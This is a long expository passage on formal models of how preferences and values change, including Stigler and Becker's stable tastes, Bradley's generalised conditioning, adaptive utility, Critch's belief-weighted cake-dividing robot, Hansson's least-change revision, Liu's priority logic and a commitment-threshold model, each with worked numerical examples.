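In Stigler and Becker's model, a household combines market goods, time and skill to produce "commodities" such as music appreciation or social distinction, and only the commodities enter its utility function. In the terms used here, people want commodities for their own sake and market goods only as means. Nobody sells music appreciation, so it has no market price, but it does have a *shadow price*, which is what it costs the person to produce one more unit.

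The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain this by supposing that listening builds up a skill, which they call music capital:

$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \dots, E_j)$$

Here $M_j$ is the music appreciation a listener produces at time j, $t_j$ is the time she spends listening, $S_j$ is her music capital and $E_j$ is her education. To take a simple case, let appreciation be skill multiplied by hours, and let an hour be worth $12 to her. When her skill is 1, a unit of appreciation costs her $12. When practice has raised her skill to 3, it costs $4. She now consumes more appreciation, as she would consume more of anything that had become cheaper, and her utility function is the same as before. (Stigler and Becker also subtract the value of the skill that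 today's listening builds for later, which gives young listeners an extra reason to listen.)

For heroin the process runs the other way. The commodity is "euphoria", and each dose reduces the user's capacity to produce it later. If that capacity halves, each unit of euphoria takes twice as much heroin and its shadow price doubles. The user's response depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly consumption responds to price. The table shows the effects for two constant elasticities, with every variable starting at 1.

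| Change in capacity | Quantity | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music capital triples | Appreciation | 1.73 | 9 |
| | Hours of listening | 0.58 | 3 |
| Capacity for euphoria halves | Euphoria | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| | Heroin | 1.41 | 0.5 |

If demand for euphoria is inelastic, the user takes more and more heroin and gets less and less euphoria from it. Stigler and Becker conclude that heroin addiction results from inelastic demand, whereas most people would say that addiction makes demand inelastic. By contrast, a person listens to more and more music only if their demand for music appreciation is elastic.

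Stigler and Becker suggest that even fashion, which looks like a clear case of changing tastes, can be explained by a constant desire for social distinction. A person's distinction is the sum of what her social environment gives her and what she contributes herself. When other people adopt a new style, they lower the first part, and she has to buy the new style to keep up. This explains why fashions mostly concern visible things that don't last long. There are fashions in clothes but not in car pistons, and more in furniture than in housing.

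They give a similar explanation for why young people adapt more than old people when society changes permanently. An older person has spent decades acquiring knowledge and skills that suit the old environment, and has few years left to benefit from new ones. She may therefore change her behaviour less than a young person with the same preferences. Inglehart's rival explanation is that people mostly keep the values they form when young. Both explanations predict that societies will change mainly through their young.

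Such explanations are worth trying before concluding that values have changed, and the one for fashion seems plausible, but it is less clear what could refute them. In an April 1976 letter, which Freedman (2016) quotes in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: George Stigler through Gary Becker's Eyes*, the editor of the *American Economic Review* complained that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not appear to generate refutable hypotheses. The published paper does contain some predictions, such as that a tax should reduce addicts' consumption only a little if the addiction is harmful in Stigler and Becker's sense, and a lot if it is beneficial. But a full test would need some measure of the capacity for euphoria other than how much heroin the person takes.

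Without limits on how people produce hidden goods, the claim that tastes are stable fits any behaviour. Suppose a woman's utility from a bundle of market goods $x$ is $u_0(x)$ at twenty and $u_1(x)$ at forty, however different these are. We can define a hidden good called satisfaction and assume that $x$ gave her $u_0(x)$ units of it at twenty and gives her $u_1(x)$ units at forty. On this description, she has only ever wanted satisfaction, so her tastes have never changed. Giving every possible outcome its own value with its own weight has the same flaw. Stigler and Becker avoid this problem only where they have independent evidence about skills, prices and incomes.

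In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) similarly objects that the assumptions about underlying beliefs that keep tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace, and no better constrained by evidence. The heroin model, for instance, has to assume a hidden good, a hidden capacity and an inelastic demand. A competing explanation, that heroin changes fundamental preferences by acting on the nervous system, has good independent support. Pregnancy and growing up also act on the nervous system. If preferences are states of the nervous system, it would be surprising if none of these ever changed a fundamental preference, and Stigler and Becker don't explain why they wouldn't.

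### Fixed desires and changing beliefs

Stigler and Becker's explanations mostly rely on changes in what a person can produce. Bradley examines models in which a person's beliefs change. In the *classical conditioning* model, all changes in preference come from new information. The *Jeffrey conditioning* model, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also allows changes in the person's prior beliefs. Both models keep her fundamental desires fixed. Bradley's third model, *generalised conditioning*, allows those to change too.

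In Jeffrey's version of decision theory, an agent assigns a desirability V(X) to any proposition X, according to how much she would like X to be true. Let $A_1, A_2, \dots$ be a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Then

$$V(X) = \sum_i P(A_i \mid X)\, V(X \text{ and } A_i)$$

Both models keep the terms $V(X \text{ and } A_i)$ fixed and change only the probabilities. If the agent becomes certain of one possibility, $A_k$, classical conditioning makes the new desirability of X equal to $V(X \text{ and } A_k)$, leaving aside the choice of zero. If she only finds some possibilities more likely, Jeffrey conditioning replaces the old probabilities with the new ones and recalculates the average.

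The woman choosing between two jobs can illustrate both kinds of conditioning. Job A is worth 0.66 to her if the firm is still promoting people and 0.42 if it has frozen promotions, and job B is worth 0.56. She thinks there is a 90% chance that promotions are open, so job A is worth 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.636, and she prefers it. If she learns for certain that the firm has frozen promotions, she updates by classical conditioning, so job A falls to 0.42 and she prefers B. If instead the interviewer only hesitates when she asks about promotions, her confidence that they are open might drop to 50%. Job A would then be worth 0.54, and she would again prefer B. This second case needs Jeffrey conditioning because she might not be able to name any proposition that she has learned. In both cases, the change in her preference is a derived change.

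The bereaved man is harder to treat this way. Both models require that he already assigned a low desirability to going to parties after this person's death, before the letter came. That may be true, since people can often imagine grief to some extent. It is less plausible for the businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes himself to charity. Before his flight, he would have needed preferences about charity in the event of a crash, and about countless other events that might have changed him but never happened. Dietrich and List object that explaining every change through information would require the agent to hold beliefs and preferences about a much larger set of things. The theory keeps the simple assumption of fixed preferences, but it makes the agent's mind implausibly complicated.

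Information also can't explain every change. Suppose the woman will find out next week whether promotions are open. There is a 90% chance that job A will then be worth 0.66 to her and a 10% chance that it will be worth 0.42. The job is now worth the average of these, 0.636, to her. She may expect her valuation to change, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average, because that expectation would already have changed her present valuation.

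This gives a way to recognise some changes that are not learning. A man of twenty might be confident that at forty he will care more about comfort and less about adventure, even if the facts about both turn out as he expects. If he is right, new information doesn't explain the change. The argument applies only to changes people foresee, so learning could still explain a survey trend across thousands of people if the trend surprised them. The argument also doesn't count against Stigler and Becker's music lover, who can predict that practice will make her listen more because her skill is growing and not just her information.

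### The same choice from different beliefs and values

It is hard to tell from people's choices alone whether their beliefs or their values have changed. Maria and Tom both give to a malaria charity, and each expects their donation to save 5,000 lives. They have also considered funding research to prevent a pandemic. Both think their money has a one in 10,000 chance of making the research succeed, and both value success as much as saving 10 million lives, so donating to the research would be worth 1,000 lives. A year later, both switch to the research. Maria now thinks the chance of success is one in 1,000. Tom hasn't changed his estimate, but he has come to care about future generations and now values success as much as saving 100 million lives.

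| | Chance of success | Value of success (lives) | Expected value (lives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at first | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Maria, a year later | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Tom, a year later | 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 |

Maria has changed her beliefs and Tom has changed his values, but they make the same donation for the same expected benefit. Similarly, an investor who buys bonds instead of shares may think a crash is likely, or may think it unlikely but strongly dislike losing money.

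A bet that pays $100 if the research succeeds could distinguish Maria from Tom, assuming that $100 is worth the same to them whether or not the research succeeds. Maria should then pay up to ten cents for the bet and Tom only one cent. But if the value of money can depend on the outcome, someone who pays ten cents may think the chance of success is one in 1,000, or she may think it is one in 10,000 and value money about ten times as much if the research succeeds.

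The problem is a general one. If s stands for the possible states of the world, the expected utility of an action x is

$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(s, x)$$

If we divide the probability of each state by some positive number $k_s$ and multiply all utilities in that state by the same number, the products of probability and utility don't change. Rescaling the new probabilities to add up to one multiplies every expected utility by the same positive number, so the agent still makes the same choices. Bets can therefore separate an agent's beliefs from its values only if we assume that the utility of a prize doesn't depend on the state in which the agent receives it.

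That assumption is reasonable for small sums of money and most everyday events, but less so when the person cares deeply about the state itself, as Maria and Tom do. Then we need other evidence, such as the reasons they give or the news they heard before they switched. A person's report can be wrong, but Tom could at least tell us that he hasn't revised his opinion of the research.

### Learning what one values

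An agent might also be unsure of her own utility function, in which case learning about herself could change her choices. In *Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) point out that standard decision theory lets new information change an agent's probabilities but not her utilities. They instead treat the utility function as something she discovers through experience.

Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, develops the idea formally. The agent has several candidate utility functions, $u(x \mid \theta_1)$, $u(x \mid \theta_2)$ and so on, where θ is her "state of mind" and represents her true preferences. She doesn't know θ, so she uses the average of the candidates, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is:

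$$U(x) = p_1\,u(x \mid \theta_1) + p_2\,u(x \mid \theta_2) + \dots$$

This is a weighted sum whose weights are probabilities. When she learns something about θ, she updates the weights by Bayes' theorem, but her true preferences stay the same.

In Houlding's main example, a shopper choosing fruit for lunch has often eaten apples but never a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 0.6 to her, and a banana is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. If she will have only one lunch, she should buy the apple, since the banana's expected value is 0.5. If she will have two, she should try the banana first. If she likes it, she has another and gets 2 in total. If she doesn't, she gets 0 and then 0.6 from an apple. This plan is worth 1.3 on average, compared with 1.2 for two apples. Cyert and DeGroot, in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), describe early experiments like this as an investment that yields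 information. Houlding thinks that test drives and free samples would make little sense if buyers already knew their preferences.

Houlding also discusses Erdem and Keane's study of three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers try brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always buy what seems best at the time. But the shoppers were probably learning how well a detergent cleans or whether it fades clothes. That is information about a means to an end, so the study isn't evidence that people learn their terminal values.

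The model applies to terminal values in the same way. Suppose the woman choosing between jobs thinks that either career or family is what ultimately matters to her, and gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of career. Then she misses her son's school play for a meeting and is miserable for a week, a reaction that is three times as likely if family is what matters. By Bayes' theorem, this likelihood ratio changes the odds to 4 to 3. A second, independent experience that is equally strong evidence for family makes them 4 to 9. With the scores used earlier (0.9 for career and 0.3 for family in job A, 0.4 and 0.8 in job B), her choices change as follows.

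| | Odds, career to family | Weight on career | Job A | Job B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.48 | A |
| After one experience | 4 to 3 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 | A |
| After two | 4 to 9 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.68 | B |

On this account, her terminal values haven't changed and she has only learned more about them, though to an observer the change would look like an ordinary reweighting.

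The limit on foreseeable change applies here too. Suppose she puts odds of 4 to 1 on career being what matters to her rather than family, which gives career a weight of 0.80. Suppose also that the chance of a miserable week is 0.75 if family is what matters and 0.25 if career is. She then has a 35% chance of a miserable week, which would lower her weight on career to 0.57. She has a 65% chance of avoiding one, which would raise it to 0.92. Weighted by those chances, the average is 0.80, the same as her present weight. So if she confidently expects motherhood to reduce the weight she puts on career, the change she expects isn't a case of learning what she already values.

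Bayes' theorem also prevents her from adopting a value she gives zero probability, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. If she is certain that religion does not matter to her for its own sake, no experience can convince her that it does. Even a tiny probability avoids this. If she starts at one in a million, thirteen experiences that each favour religion by 3 to 1 would raise the probability above one half. But she would then need a nonzero probability and a candidate utility function for every value she might ever adopt, including those she can't yet imagine. Abandoning a value raises a milder problem, because evidence can make its probability very small but can reduce it to zero only if something happens that would have been impossible had the value been hers.

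### What the learner finds out

When someone tastes a banana, she learns how much she enjoys it, which was already settled before she tasted it. It is less clear which fact she discovers when she comes to believe that family matters to her more than her career. Houlding treats θ as a fact about the agent that is settled independently of her views or wishes. Calling the change a discovery seems right if the woman was always someone who would find family life more worthwhile, but there was nothing to discover if nothing about her at twenty settled the matter.

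One possible answer is that values are whatever best explains a creature's pattern of rewards over time. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but they seek it out when they are short of salt. It is simpler to say that they always value keeping their bodies in balance than that they first disvalue salt and later value it. The same reasoning can favour a real change. What people find rewarding may differ before and after they have children, or between youth and old age. If no single set of values explains both periods more simply than two sets do, we should say that their values changed. The question is therefore partly empirical, and the answer also depends on how we measure simplicity.

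Other cases look less like discovery. Suppose a teenager believes that fame is the highest goal in life and is embarrassed by this at thirty. He has learned a lot about the world, and perhaps he always wanted something deeper that fame seemed to promise. But if he never showed any sign of wanting it, we have no particular reason to assume he did. Insisting on a deeper constant value here is much like what Stigler and Becker did with euphoria.

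An experience can also produce a value instead of revealing one. If the woman's week of misery made her care more about family, it isn't evidence of what already mattered to her. Suppose a drug made her adore whatever she saw next. A learner who treated strong feelings as evidence of existing values would conclude that she had always valued it. The learner can avoid this mistake only if the likelihoods account for how the feelings arose, and Bayes' theorem doesn't provide that information.

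The candidate utility functions are also difficult to compare, because the unit of each one is arbitrary but affects the average. Suppose we multiply all the family scores in the example by five. At the original odds of 4 to 1, job A is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.02 and job B is worth 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.12, so she takes job B before she has had either experience.

Houlding calls candidate functions *commensurable* when their scales allow a meaningful comparison. According to Houlding, Craig Boutilier solves the problem of making them commensurable for cases where every candidate has the same best and worst outcomes, which can be set at 1 and 0. This solution fails for someone who is unsure whether pleasure is good or a vice, because the best outcome on one view may be the worst on the other.

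Houlding's more general definition depends on hypothetical gambles. The agent has to compare, for example, a good family life if she truly values family with a gamble between a great career if she truly values career and some worse combination of outcome and values. If she can do this, her comparisons fix the scales. But neither candidate utility function provides these comparisons, since one based only on career doesn't cover worlds in which family is what matters. The comparisons amount to a further utility function over pairs of outcomes and states of mind. This function never changes, and it is what keeps the agent's utility function fixed while her weights change.

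The problem of Maria and Tom also arises in this comparison. A candidate's influence on choices depends on its probability multiplied by its scale, and choices at one time reveal only the product. If family counts for more than it used to, the woman may have become more confident that family matters, or she may now think more is at stake if it does.

Houlding doubts that adaptive utility explains as much as Cyert and DeGroot claim. They saw product fads as a sign that consumers were learning their preferences, but Houlding thinks it more likely that the utilities themselves change. A fashion might end for any of three reasons: its followers still want distinction but no longer get it from the old style (Stigler and Becker), they have learned that they never liked the style much (Cyert and DeGroot), or they have stopped liking it (Houlding).

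### Weights that depend on predictions

Probabilities can determine weights even when nobody is uncertain about values. This happens when one agent acts for several parties who disagree about the facts. The usual starting point is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that all members of a group, and the group as a whole, maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, and that the group goes along with any preference or indifference that all its members share. Then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions:

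$$U = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2 + \dots + w_n U_n$$

The weights don't depend on what the group later observes. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) shows that such fixed weights no longer work if the members have different beliefs. He considers two people who build a machine to act for both of them. They want its policy to be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Each person judges policies by their own beliefs.

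In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob believes the reverse. If the robot always divides the cake equally, each gets 20. But if it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy because each expects to win what is effectively a bet on the colour.

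A robot with fixed weights can't follow it. If Alice's weight is below one third, the robot gives everything to Bob, and if her weight is above two thirds, it gives everything to Alice. Between these values it splits the cake, whatever colour it sees. At exactly one third or two thirds it has some freedom to respond to the colour, but Critch proves that even then one of the two expects less than 27.

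His general result is that a Pareto-optimal policy must judge each party's utility by that party's own beliefs, and must change the weights as observations come in. After observations o and actions a, the weight of party j is proportional to

$$w_j \, P_j(o \mid a)$$

where $w_j$ is the party's initial weight and $P_j(o \mid a)$ is the probability that the party gave to those observations if the machine took those actions. With equal initial weights, a red cake gives Alice a weight of 0.9 and Bob a weight of 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it all to Bob. If both parties have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights stay constant and we get Harsanyi's formula back.

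The arithmetic is the same as for the woman who was unsure what she valued. If two parties start with weights of 4 to 1, and the second party twice gives three times as much probability as the first to what happens, the weights become 4 to 9. But here no one has learned anything about values. Alice and Bob have the same utility functions as before, and the robot follows the policy they agreed on at the start. Someone who saw only its later behaviour might think its values had drifted towards Alice's.

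The result assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thought Bob had evidence she lacked, she would want to change her beliefs first. Pareto optimality doesn't determine the initial weights, and a machine that ignores Bob completely can be Pareto optimal. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), which presents a later form of the theorem, suggests that stating these implicit bets openly could help people negotiate contracts, provided they would still honour the contract after losing the bet. In the cake example, Bob would have good reason to want a new agreement once the robot had seen red.

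Critch also considers whether the theorem could describe one person's moral thinking. A person might act as a compromise between several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and its own utility function. Suppose that in one of her outlooks God answers prayers and obedience matters most, while in another prayer has no effect and human happiness matters most. If her prayers go unanswered, the secular outlook gains weight because its predictions were more accurate, and her priorities shift from obedience towards happiness. This could feel to her like finding the answer to a moral question.

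This is odd because an unanswered prayer doesn't by itself show that happiness matters more than obedience. Critch notes that many people regard mixing "is" and "ought" this way as a type error, and he calls the hidden variable that links them in his proof a fiction. The idea can still be tested as a description of people, though. It implies that people who combine outlooks this way should shift towards the values of whichever outlook has predicted events better. If someone's values changed without such a difference in predictions, the change would need another explanation.

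The theorem also leaves out some kinds of change. A party that starts with zero weight never gains influence, however well it predicts, so an outlook the person has never held can't enter the compromise. And since each party's utility function is fixed, no party can come to judge family life or success by a new standard.

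## Theory: rules for revising what is valued

A change in one terminal value usually affects many other preferences. A woman who comes to want children may have to reconsider her job, home and savings. In *The Structure of Values and Norms*, Hansson (2001) distinguishes two ways to model such changes. An *input-assimilating* model takes an agent's present state and an input, such as a new preference, and works out the agent's next state. The state changes only when an input arrives. A *time-indexed* model gives the agent's state as a function of the date, which seems better suited to values that drift a little every year for no particular reason. Most existing rules are input-assimilating, so they best fit changes set off by an event.

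### Generalised conditioning

Unlike classical and Jeffrey conditioning, generalised conditioning lets an agent's fundamental desires change. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, starts with a *partition*, a list of propositions $A_1, A_2, \dots$ of which exactly one is true. An experience changes how probable the agent finds these propositions, how desirable she finds them, or both. Let p and v be her probabilities and desirabilities before the experience, and q and w the ones after it. Then for any proposition X,

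$$q(X) = \sum_i p(X \mid A_i)\, q(A_i)$$

$$w(X) = \sum_i \left[\, v(X \text{ and } A_i) + w(A_i) - v(A_i) \,\right] q(A_i \mid X)$$

The formula for q is Jeffrey conditioning. For each $A_i$, the formula for w takes the old desirability of X and $A_i$ being true together and adds the change in the desirability of $A_i$. It then averages the results, using the new probabilities. Desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, so a statement that must be true has a desirability of zero.

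The rule holds conditional desirabilities fixed. The conditional desirability of X given A is v(X and A) − v(A), which is how much X would add if the agent already knew A was true. In Bradley's example, someone who decides to get fit comes to like the idea of a long walk to work, but her view of how good it would be to phone her mother if she takes the walk need not change. Bradley proves that if these conditional desirabilities stay fixed for every $A_i$, the conditional probabilities do too.

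Suppose a doctor is equally likely to take a hospital post or to join a general practice. She thinks she has a 25% chance of having a child if she takes the hospital post and a 75% chance if she joins the practice. At first she doesn't want a child, so having one has a desirability of −2 and not having one has a desirability of 2. Later she comes to want one, and these values change to 5 and −5, while her probabilities stay the same. The desirability of either job with a child therefore rises by 7, and that of either job without one falls by 7.

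| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, child | 1 | 8 |
| Hospital, no child | 3 | −4 |
| Practice, child | −3 | 4 |
| Practice, no child | −1 | −8 |
| Hospital overall | 2.5 | −1 |
| Practice overall | −2.5 | 1 |

After the change, the practice is worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−8) = 1 and the hospital is worth 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × (−4) = −1, so she now prefers the practice. But if she knew whether she would have a child, she would still prefer the hospital by 4 points either way, as she did before.

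The model can also distinguish this change from a change of belief. When an experience changes only the probabilities of the $A_i$, Bradley subtracts the same amount from the desirability of each, so the gaps between them stay the same. For example, a lecturer who would much rather teach decision theory than introductory logic should prefer it just as strongly after hearing which course the head of department plans to give him. In the doctor's case, the gap between having a child and not having one went from −4 to 10, which news about her chances of having a child can't explain. News about what life with a child is like might explain it, but to represent that news we would need a finer partition that separates good experiences of parenthood from bad ones.

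Generalised conditioning is also reversible, as long as the probabilities of the $A_i$ stay above zero. If the doctor goes back to her old view of having children, all her other desirabilities return to what they were. Under this rule, a value that someone held for twenty years and then gave up therefore has no effect on their later desirabilities.

Bradley argues that conditional desirabilities should stay fixed because, if the doctor supposes that she has a child, she has already taken into account whatever difference a child makes to the two jobs. How likely a child is should make no further difference. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive and gives cases where an experience has effects beyond its content. Someone who learns about the consequences of heavy drinking by getting drunk, or about a snake in the house by standing on it, may change many other attitudes as well. He also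 proves that, given the usual axioms, an agent whose conditional preferences stay fixed must revise by generalised conditioning. Because of the possible counterexamples, he suggests that the theorem may only describe where the rule applies. The rule would not apply to the doctor if having an actual baby made her prefer the practice to the hospital even on the supposition that she has a child.

### How the partition limits the change

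Generalised conditioning covers both reweighting and reevaluation. Suppose someone's utility is a weighted sum of several values, and the partition divides outcomes into three levels of career success, with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the weight of career falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the utility of outcomes at these levels falls by 0, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, in proportion to the scores. If the utilities instead fell by 0, 0.2 and 0.2, the middle level would go from half the value of the top level to a quarter of it, so the change would include a reevaluation. The rule works out the consequences of either change in the same way, so someone using it would have to look at the pattern of shifts to see which had happened.

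A partition with only two members has no middle level, so it can't show that pattern. The doctor's case is still clear, because she used to rank having a child below not having one and now ranks it above, and changing one positive weight to another couldn't reverse that ranking.

Changing the weights of career and family together requires a partition with a member for each combination of career success and family life. If every complete outcome is a separate member, the rule holds nothing of interest fixed, and any change in the utility function counts as generalised conditioning. Giving every outcome its own value made the claim that all change is reweighting empty in the same way. A psychologist who used the rule would have to choose a fairly coarse partition in advance and then check whether people's preferences within each member stay the same.

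### Revision, contraction and the rule of least change

Bradley's formulas require exact desirabilities for everything the agent considers. Hansson works with rankings alone, adapting ideas that logicians developed for changes of belief. As Strohmaier and Messerli explain in *Preference Change*, an introduction to the subject, he represents an agent who hasn't made up her mind with a set of rankings. She holds a preference only if every ranking in the set agrees on it. For example, she may know that she prefers either *The Dispossessed* or *The Lord of the Rings* to *Death on the Nile* without having settled which. One of her rankings then puts *The Dispossessed* above *Death on the Nile*, and the other puts *The Lord of the Rings* above it.

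*Revision* adds a preference, and *contraction* removes one without putting the opposite preference in its place. Hansson has two further operations, for options that appear or disappear. A set of utility functions can represent contraction, but a single one can't, because it always ranks two options as equal or one above the other. The woman choosing between jobs A and B prefers A only while career has more than half the weight. Suppose she becomes unsure of her priorities, and every career weight from 0.4 to 0.6 seems acceptable to her. She no longer has a settled preference between A and B. She still prefers A to job C, which is worse for her career and no better for her family, because A has higher utility than C at every weight in that range.

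Revision is harder because there are usually several ways to fit a new preference in. Suppose a man prefers law to teaching and teaching to nursing, but after a long stay in hospital he comes to prefer nursing to law. He can't keep both of his earlier preferences, because together with the new one they would form a circle. Hansson says he should change his preferences as little as possible. A simple way to measure the change is to count the statements of the form "X is at least as good as Y" that hold before or after it, but not both.

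| New ranking, best first | Statements lost | Statements gained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing, law, teaching | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Teaching, nursing, law | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Nursing, teaching, law | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The rule excludes the last ranking but leaves a tie between the other two, one with nursing moved to the top and one with law moved to the bottom. Hansson breaks ties like this with a *priority index*, which lists the options that the experience has "loosened". Preferences about loosened options change before any others. If the hospital stay loosened his view of nursing, he ends up with nursing, law and teaching, but if it loosened his view of law, he ends up with teaching, nursing and law. The index records whether he now thinks better of nursing or worse of law, which can't be inferred from the new preference alone. His old ranking doesn't determine the index either, so it has to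 come from outside the model.

Strohmaier and Messerli report several reasons for changing as little as possible, mostly from the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff. Working out a new set of consistent preferences takes effort. People have often invested a lot in their existing preferences, like a reader who spent months on two long biographies before deciding which was better. They also need fairly stable preferences to make long plans, to coordinate with others and to remain recognisably the same person. These are good reasons for an agent not to change its values carelessly, but they don't show that people actually make the smallest possible change. Counting statements is also a crude way to measure the size of a change, because it gives the man's preference between two careers the same importance as his preference between two brands of tea.

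Grüne-Yanoff thinks Bradley's model should have included something similar. In *Preference change and conservatism*, he objects that the model is unrealistic, leaves out an important mechanism of change, and ignores information about similarity and incompleteness. His complaint about similarity is that Bradley has no measure of how close one desirability function is to another, so nothing in the model directs the agent to the closest new function that fits the change. Suppose we know only that the doctor has come to prefer the practice to the hospital. She may have come to want a child a little or very much, or she may have come to like general practice. Bradley's rule can be used to work out the consequences of each possibility, but not to choose between them.

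Bradley partly answers the complaint about incompleteness in his later work, where he represents an undecided agent as a group of "avatars", each with its own probabilities and desirabilities. A student who hasn't decided between biology and sociology might have one avatar that values biology at 10 and sociology at 5, and another that values them at 5 and 10. When she settles on biology, she loses the second avatar. The group of avatars closely resembles Hansson's set of rankings.

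A measure of similarity would be harder to add. With the probabilities above, the doctor prefers the practice as soon as the desirability of a child is above 3 and that of no child is below −3. There is no smallest number above 3, so there is no smallest change that gives her the new preference. If we ask only that she find the practice at least as good, the smallest change puts the desirabilities at exactly 3 and −3, which leaves her indifferent. A rule of least change for desirabilities would therefore tend to produce people who barely hold their new values, and new parents and new believers don't usually seem like that. Hansson avoids the problem because three careers can be ranked in only a finite number of ways.

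### Reordering criteria and inserting new ones

The logician Fenrong Liu's priority-based preference logic represents the reasons behind a ranking, which Bradley's and Hansson's rules do not. It derives preferences from an ordered list of criteria. To compare two options, the agent goes down the list to the first criterion that only one of them meets, and prefers the option that meets it. She can change her preferences by reordering the list or by adding or deleting criteria.

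Suppose a woman cares most about having interesting work, and next about living near her family. A research post is interesting but far from her family, and it takes up her evenings. An office job and a shop job are both dull and close to her family, but only the office job leaves her evenings free.

| Criteria, most important first | Equivalent weights | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Interest, family | 2, 1 | Research, then office and shop equally |
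| Reordered: family, interest | 2, 1 | Office and shop equally, then research |
| Inserted at the top: free evenings, interest, family | 4, 2, 1 | Office, research, shop |

As the table shows, a list of yes-or-no criteria is equivalent to a weighted sum in which each weight is larger than the sum of all the lower weights. Reordering the list is a reweighting, because every job still meets the same criteria. Adding free evenings to the list is an adoption, and interest still has twice the weight of family.

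Both changes would lead her to leave the research post for the office job, so the switch alone doesn't show which of them happened, but her view of the shop job would. If she has reordered her criteria, she would leave research for the shop too. If she has only come to care about free evenings, she would rather stay in research. A new criterion at the bottom of the list only breaks ties, so it would lead her to prefer the office to the shop and change nothing else.

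The logic is restrictive because a lower criterion can never outweigh a higher one. The woman would turn down any dull job, however close to her family, as long as an interesting one was available. The list therefore can't represent her caring slightly less about interesting work. She either keeps the old order or swaps two criteria.

*Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) describes a smoker whose case shows why reordering isn't enough. At first she prefers to smoke. She also wants a peaceful and healthy life in which her friends don't nag her, and she believes that smoking rules this out. Then she decides that the peaceful life matters more and stops smoking, but she still craves cigarettes and would smoke if that life were out of reach anyway. After some months the craving turns into an aversion, and she would now prefer not to smoke whether or not she could have the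 peaceful life.

The decision to stop can be modelled as a reordering that moves the peaceful life above smoking. But no order of those two criteria gives her the aversion. If the peaceful life is out of reach, the options differ only in whether she smokes, so the smoking criterion favours the cigarette wherever it stands in the list. To acquire the aversion, she has to delete that criterion and insert the opposite one. Cadilhac and colleagues count the aversion as a change of intrinsic preference that involves no new belief or deliberation and may be due to a change of habit. They compare it to people who give up meat for their health, miss bacon at first, and eventually lose the taste for it. If this is right, people sometimes change a terminal value by first changing their behaviour for other reasons.

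Cadilhac and colleagues also point out that Liu's operations reorder a fixed set of outcomes, so they don't by themselves cover the discovery of outcomes the agent had never considered.

### Commitment and the threshold for change

All these rules assume that something has changed, and they don't explain why an experience changes one person's preferences and not another's. One possible explanation comes from an early model by Cohen and Axelrod (1984), in which an agent tries out a policy, compares how good the results are with how good it expected them to be, and adjusts its preferences if the two differ. Over a wide range of conditions, this agent does better than one whose preferences never change. In the model, surprise causes the change, but people's preferences can also change after an experience they fully expected.

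Strohmaier and Messerli describe such a case. Doyle and Paris are medical students who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both see a patient die. They already knew that patients die and had a good idea of how it would feel, so they learn nothing new about either subject. Doyle switches to physics, while Paris stays in medicine. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that Paris was more *committed* to her preference, meaning it would take a more intense experience to change it.

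In their model, each of an agent's preferences R has a commitment c(R), which is a number. An experience has two parts: the preferences it suggests, and an intensity I. Let P be the agent's old set of preferences and let C contain every consistent ranking that includes what the experience suggests. If the agent changes at all, the new ranking Q is the one in C that gives up the least commitment:

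$$Q = \underset{O \in C}{\arg\min} \sum_{R \in P,\; R \notin O} c(R)$$

The agent changes if and only if the intensity is greater than the commitment it would have to give up:

$$I > \sum_{R \in P,\; R \notin Q} c(R)$$

The patient's death suggests preferring physics to medicine, with an intensity of 7. This exceeds Doyle's commitment to medicine over physics, which is 6, so he changes his preference. Paris keeps hers because her commitment is 8.

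This calculation assumes that the students can put physics above medicine without giving up any other preference, which is true if they rank biology last. But suppose Doyle ranks biology between the two, with a commitment of 6 to medicine over physics, 3 to medicine over biology and 2 to biology over physics. There are then three rankings without ties that put physics above medicine.

| New ranking, best first | Commitments given up | Total |
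|---|---|---|
| Physics, medicine, biology | 6 + 2 | 8 |
| Biology, physics, medicine | 6 + 3 | 9 |
| Physics, biology, medicine | 6 + 3 + 2 | 11 |

Even the easiest way to change his preference now has a difficulty of 8, so an experience of intensity 7 leaves him in medicine. His preference for medicine over physics is no stronger than before, but it is harder to change because another preference depends on it. The model predicts that people will change isolated preferences more easily than ones that support many others.

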